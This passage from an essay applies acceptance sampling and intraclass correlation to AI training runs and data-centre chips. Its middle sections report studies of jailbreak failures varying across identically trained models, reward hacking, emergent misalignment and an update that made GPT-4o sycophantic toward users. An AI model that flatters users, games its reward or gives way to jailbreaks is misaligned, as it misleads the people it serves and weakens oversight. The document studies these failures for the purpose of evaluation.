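**The inspector knows p.** A manufacturer with years of records may know its defect rate, but an outside inspector usually starts without it. Puntel, who studied incoming inspection at a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, points out that the buyer has to inspect some parts to estimate the rate before it can decide whether to inspect. Estimating the rate can take a lot of work when it is close to break-even. The department store would have to check about 16,000 transactions for the gap between 0.1% and 0.05% to equal two standard errors. A few hundred tests are enough for a supplier far from break-even, like the one that made the circuits.

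**The process stays stable.** According to Emmanuel Papadakis, the rule assumes that somebody monitors the process continuously with control charts and that no batch made while it was out of control reaches the buyer. A chart can be slow to detect a moderate change. If the process described earlier goes from 4% to 6% defective, each sample of 200 has about a 9% chance of exceeding the limit, so detecting the change takes ten or eleven samples on average, or about 2,100 tests.

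If quality varies from lot to lot, sampling can be much cheaper than either extreme. Suppose a test costs $1 and a missed defect $20, so that the break-even rate is 5%. These are the average costs for the lots of 50 with 4% defective:

| How the lots vary | Test nothing | Test five, and the rest if any is defective | Test everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable process, 4% defective | $40 | $43 | $50 |
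| Four lots in five are perfect, the rest come from a process with 20% defective | $40 | $23 | $50 |

An inspector who knew only the average would apply Deming's rule, test nothing, and pay $17 more per lot than necessary in the unstable case. In the stable case, sampling costs only $3 more than testing nothing, which is a small price for protection if the inspector doubts that the process is stable.

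The inspector can test every unit unless the test is destructive, as in NIST's example of the bullets. In that case, if the process is stable and p is known, the army can only buy the lot untested or not buy it, because it would learn nothing about the other bullets by firing some of them. In practice the army fires some because it does not fully trust the stated rate.

**The calculation assumes that the costs are known and add up.** Puntel objects that both costs are hard to work out because the figures come from several departments. An analyst without good figures may overestimate the cost of a missed defect and end up testing everything. Deming himself wrote that nobody can put a dollar value on an unhappy customer. Costs may also not add up unit by unit. If a whole product line is recalled after one dangerous failure, the next failure costs far less than the first, and the straight-line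 calculation no longer applies.

**Inspection may affect p.** *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that the prospect of rejection motivates suppliers to send lots better than the agreed limit, and Puntel thinks this indirect effect is probably much more important than the direct effect of inspection. A supplier whose lots keep failing must either improve or lose the customer. A buyer who stops testing because p is low may therefore find that it rises. Deming would probably answer that pressure alone achieves little, since workers cannot remove common causes and a rejected lot doesn't show managers what to fix. That is a good argument against blaming workers, but a management that pays for rejected lots has a reason to look for the fault.

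The evidence from factories is mixed. In the manufacturing cases Papadakis examined, companies saved money by testing everything where the rule called for it. Deming hoped that better control would eventually make such testing unnecessary, but in several of the cases it remained necessary indefinitely. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) reports that some makers of car parts now deliver a million units in a row without a defect, which leaves few defects for a buyer to find. Baudin limits this to mature industries and says that high-technology products are obsolete by the time the processes for making them are mature.

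### Limiting defects without assuming stability

An inspector who can test and replace units can limit the average share of defective ones that get through, however unstable production is. The simplest method is Dodge and Romig's complete inspection of rejected lots. Kinney (1990), in *Acceptance Sampling*, gives an example in which one defective unit in a sample of 100 leads to a complete test. If a large lot has a share x defective, it passes with probability (1 − x)^100 and otherwise leaves the inspection with no defective units, so the average share afterwards is

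**x(1 − x)^100**

This is 0.09% for a lot with 0.1% defective, 0.37% for a lot with 1% and 0.03% for a lot with 5%. It never exceeds 0.37%, because the worse a lot is, the more likely the inspector is to find out and clean it. This maximum is called the *average outgoing quality limit*. The limit applies to each lot separately, so it holds however much lots vary.

Many factories produce a continuous flow of units with no natural lots. Dodge published a plan for them in 1943, but it required a process in control. In 1945 Abraham Wald, who devised the sequential test, and Jacob Wolfowitz published plans that do not. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, describes a simple version:

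1. The inspector divides the units, in order of production, into segments of k units, and treats B segments as a block.
2. In each segment in turn, the inspector tests one unit drawn at random and replaces it if it is defective.
3. If the number of defective units found reaches m before the block ends, the inspector tests every unit in the remaining segments and replaces all the defective ones.
4. The count starts again with the next block.

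The average share of defective units left in a block is then at most

**(k − 1)/k × m/B**

With segments of ten units (k = 10), blocks of 100 segments (B = 100) and m = 3, the limit is 2.7%. If a share q of a segment is defective, the tested unit is defective with probability q, and the other k − 1 units contain (k − 1)q defective ones on average. An average of k − 1 defective units therefore get through for each one that sampling finds, even if q changes from segment to segment. Sampling stops after m finds, so on average at most (k − 1)m defective units remain among the block's kB units.

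Wald and Wolfowitz boasted that even Maxwell's demon, the imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules one by one, could not push the average above the limit if it took over the factory. Girshick replied that the demon could still make the quality so "highly variable and spotty" that the guarantee would lose much of its value. In the example above, it could make 970 good units followed by 30 defective ones. The inspector would not find the third defective unit until the last segment, too late to test anything else, so 27 would get through. Those 27 are exactly 2.7% of the block, but one customer might receive all of them.

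A version based on Wald's sequential test needs the least inspection when the process is stable, but has a worse form of this problem. The inspector starts testing every unit when the number of defective units found exceeds a line that rises with the number of segments sampled, so a long run of good units increases the number of defects allowed. Suppose the line starts at 3 and rises by 0.01 with each segment of ten units. After 1,000 clean segments it stands at 13. If every unit then becomes defective, the inspector must find 14 before complete testing begins, and by then 126 others have passed untested. As a remedy, Girshick describes adding a lower line and restarting the count whenever the results reach it. He also suggests sampling more heavily after a bad stretch.

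These plans require accurate, non-destructive tests and the power to hold back and replace units. They suit routine work where occasional errors are tolerable. The US Census Bureau used a related plan to control mistakes in coding answers and punching cards.

### Units that fail together

Girshick measured clustering with the intraclass correlation, which also determines how much a sample from one lot reveals about the process behind it. Suppose an inspector tests n units from one lot to estimate the process's average share of defective units. The variance of the estimate is the sum of the n separate variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

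**p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)**

With independent units it would be p(1 − p)/n. The clustered sample is therefore as precise as a smaller sample of independent units, whose size is the *effective sample size*:

**n / (1 + (n − 1)r)**

| Units tested from one lot | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 1 |

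If units have an intraclass correlation of r, the effective sample size never exceeds 1/r, however many the inspector tests. At r = 1, as with exact copies of a model's weights, tests after the first add no information. Even a small correlation matters in a large sample. The weights of 1848 sovereigns had an intraclass correlation within bags of about 0.02. This estimate comes from the bag averages and is probably too high. With a correlation of 0.02, a thousand coins from one bag would show the Mint's average weight about as precisely as 48 coins from 48 different bags.

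Clustering does not weaken a claim about the lot itself if the inspector draws at random from the whole lot. At r = 1, a single unit reveals the quality of every other unit in its lot. Clustering does weaken the claim when the inspector draws from one part of a lot to judge all of it, or from one lot to judge a process. *Two-Stage Acceptance Sampling by Attributes* (1952) deals with dried fruit and nuts packed in boxes. Finding and opening a box takes many times as much work as examining one more fruit, so inspectors prefer to take many fruits from few boxes, but defects may be concentrated in some boxes. If r is 0.1 within boxes, 100 fruits from one box give as much information as about 9 independent ones. Taking ten from each of ten boxes gives as much as 53, and taking one from each of 100 boxes gives as much as 100.

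The effective sample size measures the precision of an average, and it can mislead when the inspector allows no defective units, because the chance of a clean sample also depends on how the defects cluster. For some of these foods, the 1952 paper proposes modelling the counts with the negative hypergeometric distribution, now usually called the beta-binomial. If a process follows this distribution, with an average of 1% defective and r = 0.1 within lots, 299 units from one lot will all be good 72% of the time, compared with 5% for independent units. Putting the effective sample size of 9.7 into the simple formula would give 91%. Most of the clean samples come from lots that are better than average, so they are poor evidence about the process. If the inspector instead takes one unit from each of 299 lots that vary independently, the chance of a clean sample is 5%.

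## How far AI development is a stable process

AI development is close to a stable process when developers repeat a training run and change only the random numbers. It is less stable when they adjust a model already in use, and much less stable when they build its successor.

### Repeated runs of one recipe

A developer's *recipe* is everything fixed before training starts, including the data, the training method and the size of the model. Training also uses random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting number called the *seed*. These random numbers set the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different models.

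If the unit is a trained model, training runs that differ only in their random seed are a stable process almost by definition. Each run is an independent draw from the same recipe and has the same chance of failing a given evaluation, though the resulting models may differ greatly. If the unit is an output, those differences cause clustering, because all the outputs of one run share its peculiarities, like coins from the same bag.

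In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test pictures, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated one.

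The team calls a recipe *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average time a person stays infectious. Early figures are therefore not enough to work out β and D separately. Growth of 20% a day could mean a β of 0.4 and a D of 5 days, or a β of 0.3 and a D of 10 days. Yet in the standard epidemic model, the first epidemic peaks with 15% of the population infected and the second with 30%. Similarly, training data may not determine how a model should treat unfamiliar input, in which case its behaviour there depends on the random seed.

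The effect also appeared in BERT, an early language model from Google. D'Amour and colleagues trained it five times and adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the usual test, but some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. The correlation between a model's gender associations for various professions and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

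van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). Accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two runs, both of the largest model, whose training error had suddenly spiked. Two bad runs in ten is a rate of 20%, but the 95% range runs from about 3% to 56%. Runs with similar accuracy also got different questions right. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers, two seeds typically agreed at about 0.5.

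### Safety training also varies from run to run

None of those models had learned to refuse harmful requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested 150 that had. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training.) They started from models of a billion parameters, which other researchers had trained on 25 datasets with three seeds each. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, and collected 20 answers from each resulting model to 3,212 jailbreaks. Then they compared failure rates prompt by prompt:

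| What the two models have in common | Correlation of their failure rates |
|---|---|
| Same initial training run, same safety examples in a different order | 0.984 |
| Same data, separate initial training runs | 0.811 |
| Different data, separate initial training runs | 0.779 |

Two models trained separately on the same data differed in their weaknesses almost as much as two models trained on different data. Even repeating a run with the same seed gave a correlation of only 0.844, because small irregularities in the processors' calculations changed the course of training. The same type of attack was the most effective against both models in only 27% of pairs of separately trained models.

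The dataset accounted for 49% of the variation in models' overall failure rates, the initial training run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%, though all three shares have wide margins of error. A developer who repeats only the cheap last stage of training therefore learns little about the recipe's average failure rate. Within one dataset, models built on the same initial run have an intraclass correlation of about 32/(32 + 19), or 0.63. Ten of them provide as much information about that average as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.63), or about 1.5, models trained separately from the start.

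These models are small, and the obstacle to training larger ones repeatedly is the amount of computing required. According to Chang and colleagues, another team trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, and each run took about 15,000 hours on a high-end chip.

Fine-tuning takes less compute, so researchers can repeat it more often. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless question-and-answer data, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In every combination, fine-tuning made the model fulfil more unsafe requests. The direction of the change was thus predictable, but its size varied. In the combination with the widest gap between seeds, the models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests. Random variation in the answers could by itself produce a gap of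 4 or 5 percentage points among five identical models, and the other combinations had narrower gaps, so the typical effect of the seed is smaller.

A method that improves models on average can make a particular model worse. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. One method in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reduced it by 27.7 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 28.6 points, and roughly a fifth of runs got worse. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same training objective gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, which differed more from each other than the two objectives being compared did.

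### A small update that went wrong

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. On 28 April it began to withdraw the update because the new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

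OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. This time the adjustments concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the combined adjustments weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

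It also tested the combined model before release:

- Its standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- A small number of users tried the new version in a comparison with the old one, and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.
- None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy.

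OpenAI released the update based on users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The update had trained the model partly to win users' approval, which was also what the comparison measured. A larger sample would therefore only have given a more precise estimate of how much users liked being flattered.

The company's record with earlier updates could not have settled the matter either. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Even if none of the five had serious faults, that would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 45% of such updates do. This bound also holds only if the company made every update in the same way, and for this one it had added a new reward signal.

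Updates often go well because they keep most of what came before. Repeating the same safety training on the same base model hardly changed its weaknesses (the correlation was 0.984). But small changes at the wrong point can matter. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which versions of one model differed only in the last 1% of their initial training data, yet refused different requests after identical further training.

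### Steps between generations

A developer may change the data, training method, scale and tools all at once when it builds a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to years of research and big bets in initial training, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment.

The research group Epoch AI measures the size of such steps with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. On that scale, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, from GPT-5, from August 2025. Thirteen models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, one every 53 days on average, and each raised the record by about 2.2 points on average. Anthropic's Opus models show the steps within one product line:

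| Model | Release | Days since the last | Index score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | | 143.0 | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 | 144.4 | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 111 | 150.0 | +5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 155.0 | +5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 | 155.9 | +1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 157.7 | +1.8 |
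| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 | 161.6 | +3.9 |

Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. Version numbers and the time between releases don't show how much a model has changed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which belongs to a new class of models, twelve days after Opus 4.8, and it scored 4.8 points higher.

### Why a control chart doesn't work here

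To set the limits of a Shewhart control chart, practitioners commonly want at least 20 earlier batches, all made under the same conditions and measured in the same way. With fewer, the estimate of how much batches ordinarily vary is less precise. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate with 20 measurements, and from about 0.6 to 2.5 times with six.

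The table gives only six changes. They average 3.1 points, with a standard deviation of 2.0. On a chart with limits at three standard deviations, anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 9 would count as normal, so the chart would detect almost nothing. At the same pace, Anthropic would need nearly four years to release 20 Opus models.

Over four years the conditions would not stay the same. Epoch AI finds that the record rose by 6 points a year among older kinds of model, and has risen by 14 a year since September 2024, when the first *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, appeared. Its earlier analysis also found that progress became much faster, going from about 8 points a year to about 15, but dated the change to April 2024. In control-chart terms, the new training methods were a special cause, and limits calculated from earlier models would no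 longer apply.

The measurements change too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark. Once models reach the maximum score on a test, it cannot show whether the next one is more capable. Developers then need a harder test and must start a new series of comparable results.

An inspector could chart each model's distance from a trend instead of its score. Epoch does something similar when it forecasts the next record. For 12 November 2026 its trend line gives 168.0 points, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1. That range is almost ten points wide, as much as the record rises in eight months. Epoch had to combine models from several developers, whose recipes differ, to get even 13 for the line. Combining them is reasonable for following the industry, but the resulting line doesn't show whether one developer's process is under control.

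### What does carry over

Some properties of new models are nevertheless predictable. Epoch's line fits well, since none of the 13 record-setting models is more than about 2.2 points from it. (Epoch drew the line through those same models, so this says more about the past than the future.) Developers also rely on *scaling laws*, formulas for how a model's average error in predicting text falls as they add parameters and data. The usual form is

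**error = E + A/N^α + B/T^β**

where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens in the training data. The developer trains a series of small models, finds the values of E, A, B, α and β that fit them best, and calculates the error of a much larger model before paying to train it. If α is 0.3, for instance, ten times as many parameters halve the second term. The formula assumes that the rest of the recipe stays the same.

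van der Wal and colleagues found that such regular improvement with size held whatever the seed. They also found that patterns in the weights of smaller models could identify the two bad runs of the 410-million-parameter model. This worked for every smaller size except the very smallest. It might have allowed a developer to stop a bad run early, but the method became reliable only after 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

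A scaling law predicts an average over a great many tokens, so local oddities largely cancel out, like the errors of coins in a big pile. A safety failure is often one of those oddities. In *emergent misalignment*, for example, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models this way, with two seeds each. Two of the models became misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, so an inspector who tested only small models would have had little reason to expect the misalignment.

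Three more models became misaligned with one seed but not the other. Part of that disagreement comes from the cut-off for statistical significance. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, alignment scores fell by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other, but only the larger fall met the cut-off.

Even this kind of failure is partly predictable. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and its susceptibility. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict its alignment scores afterwards. An inspector can use these findings to decide where to look, but they don't replace testing the new model.

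The overall level of misaligned behaviour may also persist between generations. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, was far more capable than Opus 4.8 but showed about as little misaligned behaviour in its automated tests. This is only one comparison, and the tests covered only the kinds of misbehaviour Anthropic had thought to include.

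Developers have therefore been best at predicting averages: the error in predicting text, accuracy on familiar tasks and the overall index score. They have been worse at predicting how often safety training fails, and much worse at predicting which prompts will make it fail or how a model will handle unusual input. They had no earlier measurements to extrapolate from for a new kind of fault, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy.

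### Mass-produced models

AI development comes closest to a stable process when a company repeatedly fine-tunes one base model by a fixed procedure, for example once for each customer. The company could soon collect 20 comparable models, plot their failure rates on a control chart and investigate any that fell outside the limits. The classical methods should work in this case, but Mood's theorem would also apply. If the failure rate were stable and known, testing a sample of models would reveal nothing more about the untested ones.

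However, each customer's data would differ, and Fraser and colleagues' results show that the seed adds variation too. The company would have to keep customers with very different data on separate charts. Fine-tuned models also don't form one lot just because there are many of them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that were tagged as derivatives of four small ones. Those chosen for closer study ranged from coding assistants to models whose makers had deliberately removed the ability to refuse. An inspector could use a random sample to estimate the share of defective models on the site that day, but could infer little from it about the next model uploaded.

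### When results may be pooled

An inspector may pool results from several models if these conditions hold:

1. The models come from the same recipe, or differ only in ways that earlier comparisons have shown not to affect the property in question.
2. The inspector measured that property in every model with the same test.
3. The separate results differ no more than chance would explain.
4. For any claim about a model that nobody has tested, the sample size is the number of models, not the number of outputs.

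Runs with new seeds meet the first condition automatically. An update meets it only for properties that the change is known not to affect. OpenAI could not have shown that its update would leave sycophancy unchanged. Successive frontier models usually don't meet the condition, so each one is a new lot. Results from older models can still help the inspector choose the tests, but they don't justify running fewer tests.

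*ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a small Turkish language model, gives figures for checking the third condition. Three runs on identical data failed an identity test 3, 9 and 18 times in 50 trials each. The average is 10 failures, or 20%. To see whether chance explains the differences, the inspector adds up the squared distances from the average and divides by the variance that independent trials would have:

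**(7² + 1² + 8²) / (50 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 14.25**

If the three runs had the same failure rate, the result should be around 2 and would reach 14 less than once in a thousand times. The runs therefore differ in failure rate, and treating their 150 trials as independent would make the estimate of 20% look too precise. The counts suggest an intraclass correlation of about 0.12 within runs, which gives an effective sample size of 150/(1 + 49 × 0.12), or about 22 trials.

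*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) accounts for variation between training runs by reducing each run to one average score before comparing training methods. Its main error bars come from pooled evaluation samples and, as it notes, can understate that variation. With four or five runs per method, even the clearest possible difference would arise by chance 0.8% of the time, regardless of the number of outputs per run.

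The third condition is easy to meet when failures are rare, because every run may come out clean. Suppose a developer trains 20 models from one recipe, and an inspector finds no failures in 299 outputs from each. Together, the 5,980 clean outputs show, with 95% confidence, that on average fewer than 0.05% of these 20 models' outputs fail. A prediction about a 21st model rests on a sample of 20 models, so the same results show only that fewer than 14% of the models from this recipe would fail the inspection every time.

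## Sampling chips for faults, tampering and forbidden use

Chips are more like coins than anything else that goes into AI. Factories make them in batches, each has its own serial number, and an inspector can pick one out and test it. The inspector may want to know whether the chips compute correctly, whether someone has altered or replaced any of them, or what their owners have used them for. The number of chips to examine depends on how many might be bad and how reliably one examination reveals a bad chip. Both differ widely among these three questions.

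### Electrical tests on every chip, stress tests on a few

Chip makers test every chip electrically before they ship it. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of test. In a scan test, a machine uses circuitry built into the chip to feed in signals and read out the response. In a functional test, the chip runs programs. These tests leave the chip intact. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, reports that chip makers often consider it impractical to test a chip for more than several minutes.

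An electrical test shows whether a chip works now. To find out whether it will still work years from now, makers run chips for weeks at high temperature and voltage. This leaves the chips unfit for sale, so makers can test only a sample this way.

JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body, sets out the usual sampling plan in *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2009). The main life test runs 77 chips from each of three lots for 1,000 hours at 125 °C or more, and none of the 231 may fail. Slides from NASA (2023) give the same numbers for a later revision of the standard.

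This plan allows no defective units, so the zero-failure formula applies. If 1% of chips would fail, the chance that all 231 survive is 0.99^231, or 9.8%. Zero failures therefore excludes a failure rate of 1% or more with just over 90% confidence. JEDEC's table gives 230 as the minimum sample size for this claim.

The claim is about failures in 1,000 hours at 125 °C, and turning that into years of ordinary use requires a model of how heat speeds up wear. The usual one is

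**acceleration = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]**

where the temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly a type of wear depends on heat. JEDEC's example assumes an E of 0.7 electronvolts and normal use at 55 °C. The acceleration is then about 78, and 1,000 hours in the test correspond to nine years of use. If E were 0.4, the acceleration would be only 12, and the same test would correspond to about 16 months. JEDEC cautions that the test doesn't necessarily demonstrate the lifetime that a particular use requires.

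The 231 chips also support a weaker claim about future production than 231 independent chips would, because they come from only three lots. JEDEC asks for non-consecutive lots so that the sample reflects some of the variation in manufacturing. But if chips from the same lot have an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the 231 chips are as informative about the average failure rate as 27 independent ones. If all three lots pass, this shows with 90% confidence only that fewer than 54% of lots would fail the test. A new product from a qualified family can qualify with a single lot. For a unique and expensive component, the standard permits a third of the usual sample, and 77 chips without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

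A limit of 1% is also loose by industry standards. It equals 10,000 chips per million, whereas Mitra and colleagues put the industry's target for defects that escape factory testing at 100 to 500 per million over a chip's lifetime. Even if the life test revealed every such defect, a process with 5,000 defective chips per million would pass 31% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 500 per million with 90% confidence would take 4,605 chips without a failure, and ruling out 100 per million would take 23,025. JEDEC notes that estimating failure rates usually requires larger samples than qualification does. Its separate table for early failures requires fewer chips because it uses 60% confidence. A maker can then demonstrate a rate of 500 per million with 1,833 chips without a failure, but a process at that limit would pass 40% of the time.

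Like the FDA for software, JEDEC requires a new qualification after certain changes, including a new wafer size, new wiring materials, and a reduction of more than 20% in the size of the smallest feature.

### Faults that the factory missed

The most harmful chips are often those that seem to work. In *silent data corruption*, a program finishes normally but gives a wrong result without warning. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 of every million chips in Google's data centres are defective despite passing factory tests, and that about 1,000 of those cause silent errors. The rate of chips causing silent errors ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, with no clear improvement from older to newer generations. The platforms are hard to compare, though, because older ones had been in service longer and the tests had improved. Meta (2025) also reports about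 one fault per thousand devices, and *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rate for processors.

The factory had tested every one of these chips, not just a sample, but the tests missed the defects, partly because the errors are rare. On processors that Google knew to be faulty, the median rate of wrong outputs was 820,000 per billion hours of checking, or one every 1,200 hours. Faulty AI accelerators running training jobs had a similar rate, one every 1,100 hours. If such errors came at random, a five-minute test would expose a typical faulty chip less than once in 10,000 attempts. Factory tests are designed to provoke errors and catch most defects far more often than that.

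Errors also depend on what else the chip is doing. Vavelidou and colleagues argue that the defects most likely to escape the factory are *inconsistent*. The same instruction, with the same inputs, sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes a wrong one, depending on the voltages and the instructions before it. Their tool, ITHICA, inserts a second copy of many instructions into an ordinary program and compares the results. They ran it on more than 3,000 of Google's servers that were suspect or known to be faulty, and detected 100 defective ones. ITHICA's checks found 39% more defective servers than the checks already present in the same programs. Only one of the servers they analysed made errors when they tested a single instruction in isolation. The others made errors only when running longer sequences, in some cases whole programs.

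An assay shows what a coin is made of, but a test of a chip, like a test of a model, covers only some of the conditions under which it will operate. A chip that passes could still fail under the others.

Some chips also deteriorate. Mitra and colleagues list how Google found the defective machines of one widely used platform:

| How Google found them | Share of defective machines |
|---|---|
| A few days of tests after installation, before any real work | 12% |
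| Later tests, during quiet periods or repairs | 29% |
| Investigation of crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks built into important software | 10% |

Google returns fewer than a tenth of its defective chips to their makers, and picks the ones that look most instructive. Of the returned chips, 29% failed tests they had once passed, and in 36% the maker could not reproduce any fault. These shares may not hold for defective chips in general because Google does not choose the returned chips at random.

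Large training runs use enough chips to encounter these faults regularly. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent errors, while Google estimated that a silent error occurred every week or two when it trained Gemini. These figures cover only the errors that someone noticed. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre chip and found that only 1% of the corrupted results were infinite or not numbers. The other 99% were ordinary-looking numbers, which a simple check for impossible values would not catch.

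An acceptance plan helps little with defects this rare. If 0.1% of chips are faulty, the plan that tests 299 units and allows no defective ones accepts a lot 74% of the time, even with a perfect test. A site with 100,000 chips would then still have about 100 faulty ones, and the operator has to test every chip to find them. By Deming's rule for stable processes, testing every chip at this fault rate is worthwhile if a missed faulty chip costs more than 1,000 times as much as a test. If the test finds only 12% of faulty chips, as Google's did before deployment, a missed chip must cost about 8,000 times as much as a test. A chip that can spoil a computation shared by thousands of others could well cost that much.

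Data-centre operators now test their fleets repeatedly. A Meta engineer wrote in a company blog post, quoted by Data Center Knowledge, that each processor used to get only a few hours of testing at the start, with further tests "typically conducted via sampling". A random sample is still a good way to estimate the overall fault rate, but it has to be large. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value (one standard error) would require testing about 100,000 chips.

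### Altered and counterfeit chips

A chip can compute correctly and still not be what the buyer ordered. Someone may have changed its design, tampered with it after manufacture, or replaced it with a different chip. The number of chips an inspector must examine depends on which of these happened.

A change in the design affects every chip made from it, so the intraclass correlation is 1 and examining one chip thoroughly is as good as examining a thousand. But a thorough examination is difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists as an open problem how to check whether a chip's scanned layout matches its design files.

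If someone has altered individual chips, the inspector has to find at least one of them. Suppose a site has N chips, D of them altered, and the inspector examines n at random. Each altered chip escapes with probability 1 − n/N, so all D escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^D. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspector needs

**n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/D))**

For a site of 100,000 chips, the exact hypergeometric formula gives these numbers, rounded:

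| Altered chips | Random inspections for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2,950 | 3% |
| 10 | 25,900 | 26% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 95% |

With ten altered chips, an inspector who stopped after 300 would find one of them only 3% of the time.

The number of chips at the site matters here, although it hardly affected the earlier acceptance plans. Those plans were meant to exclude a share of defective units, such as 1%. An inspector worried about ten altered chips is trying to exclude a fixed number, and ten are twice as hard to find among 200,000 chips as among 100,000. Whether random inspection is worthwhile therefore depends on how many altered chips it would take to do serious damage. If the number is 1,000, then 300 inspections are a good safeguard. If one is enough, the inspector has to examine practically the whole site or rely on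 protecting chips during manufacture and transport.

These figures assume that an inspection always recognises an altered chip. If it does so half the time, the number of inspections needed doubles, to about 600 for 1,000 altered chips and 52,000 for ten. If it does so one time in five, inspecting all 100,000 chips would have only an 89% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

False alarms become a problem in the larger samples. Suppose an inspection wrongly flags one good chip in 1,000. Among 25,900 chips, the inspector would flag about 26 good ones and, on average, between two and three of the ten altered ones. Every flagged chip would need closer examination before anyone accused the owner of tampering.

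The chance of finding altered chips also depends on how the inspector draws them. Examining every chip in a few servers saves the work of opening more, but is less likely to find altered chips that are grouped together. Suppose each server holds eight chips, and 1,000 altered chips from one shipment fill 125 servers. Opening 37 servers and examining all 296 chips gives a 31% chance of finding an altered one, compared with 95% for a similar number of chips drawn individually from the whole site. To reach 95%, the inspector would have to open 295 servers. Examining one chip from each would be enough in this example, but only because every chip in an affected server is altered.

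### What American export rules require

The United States already requires independent tests of some AI chips, and it accepts tests of samples. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, began to consider licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the product undergoes independent testing in the United States "to verify its performance specifications" (BIS, 2026). The tests must take place before export, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

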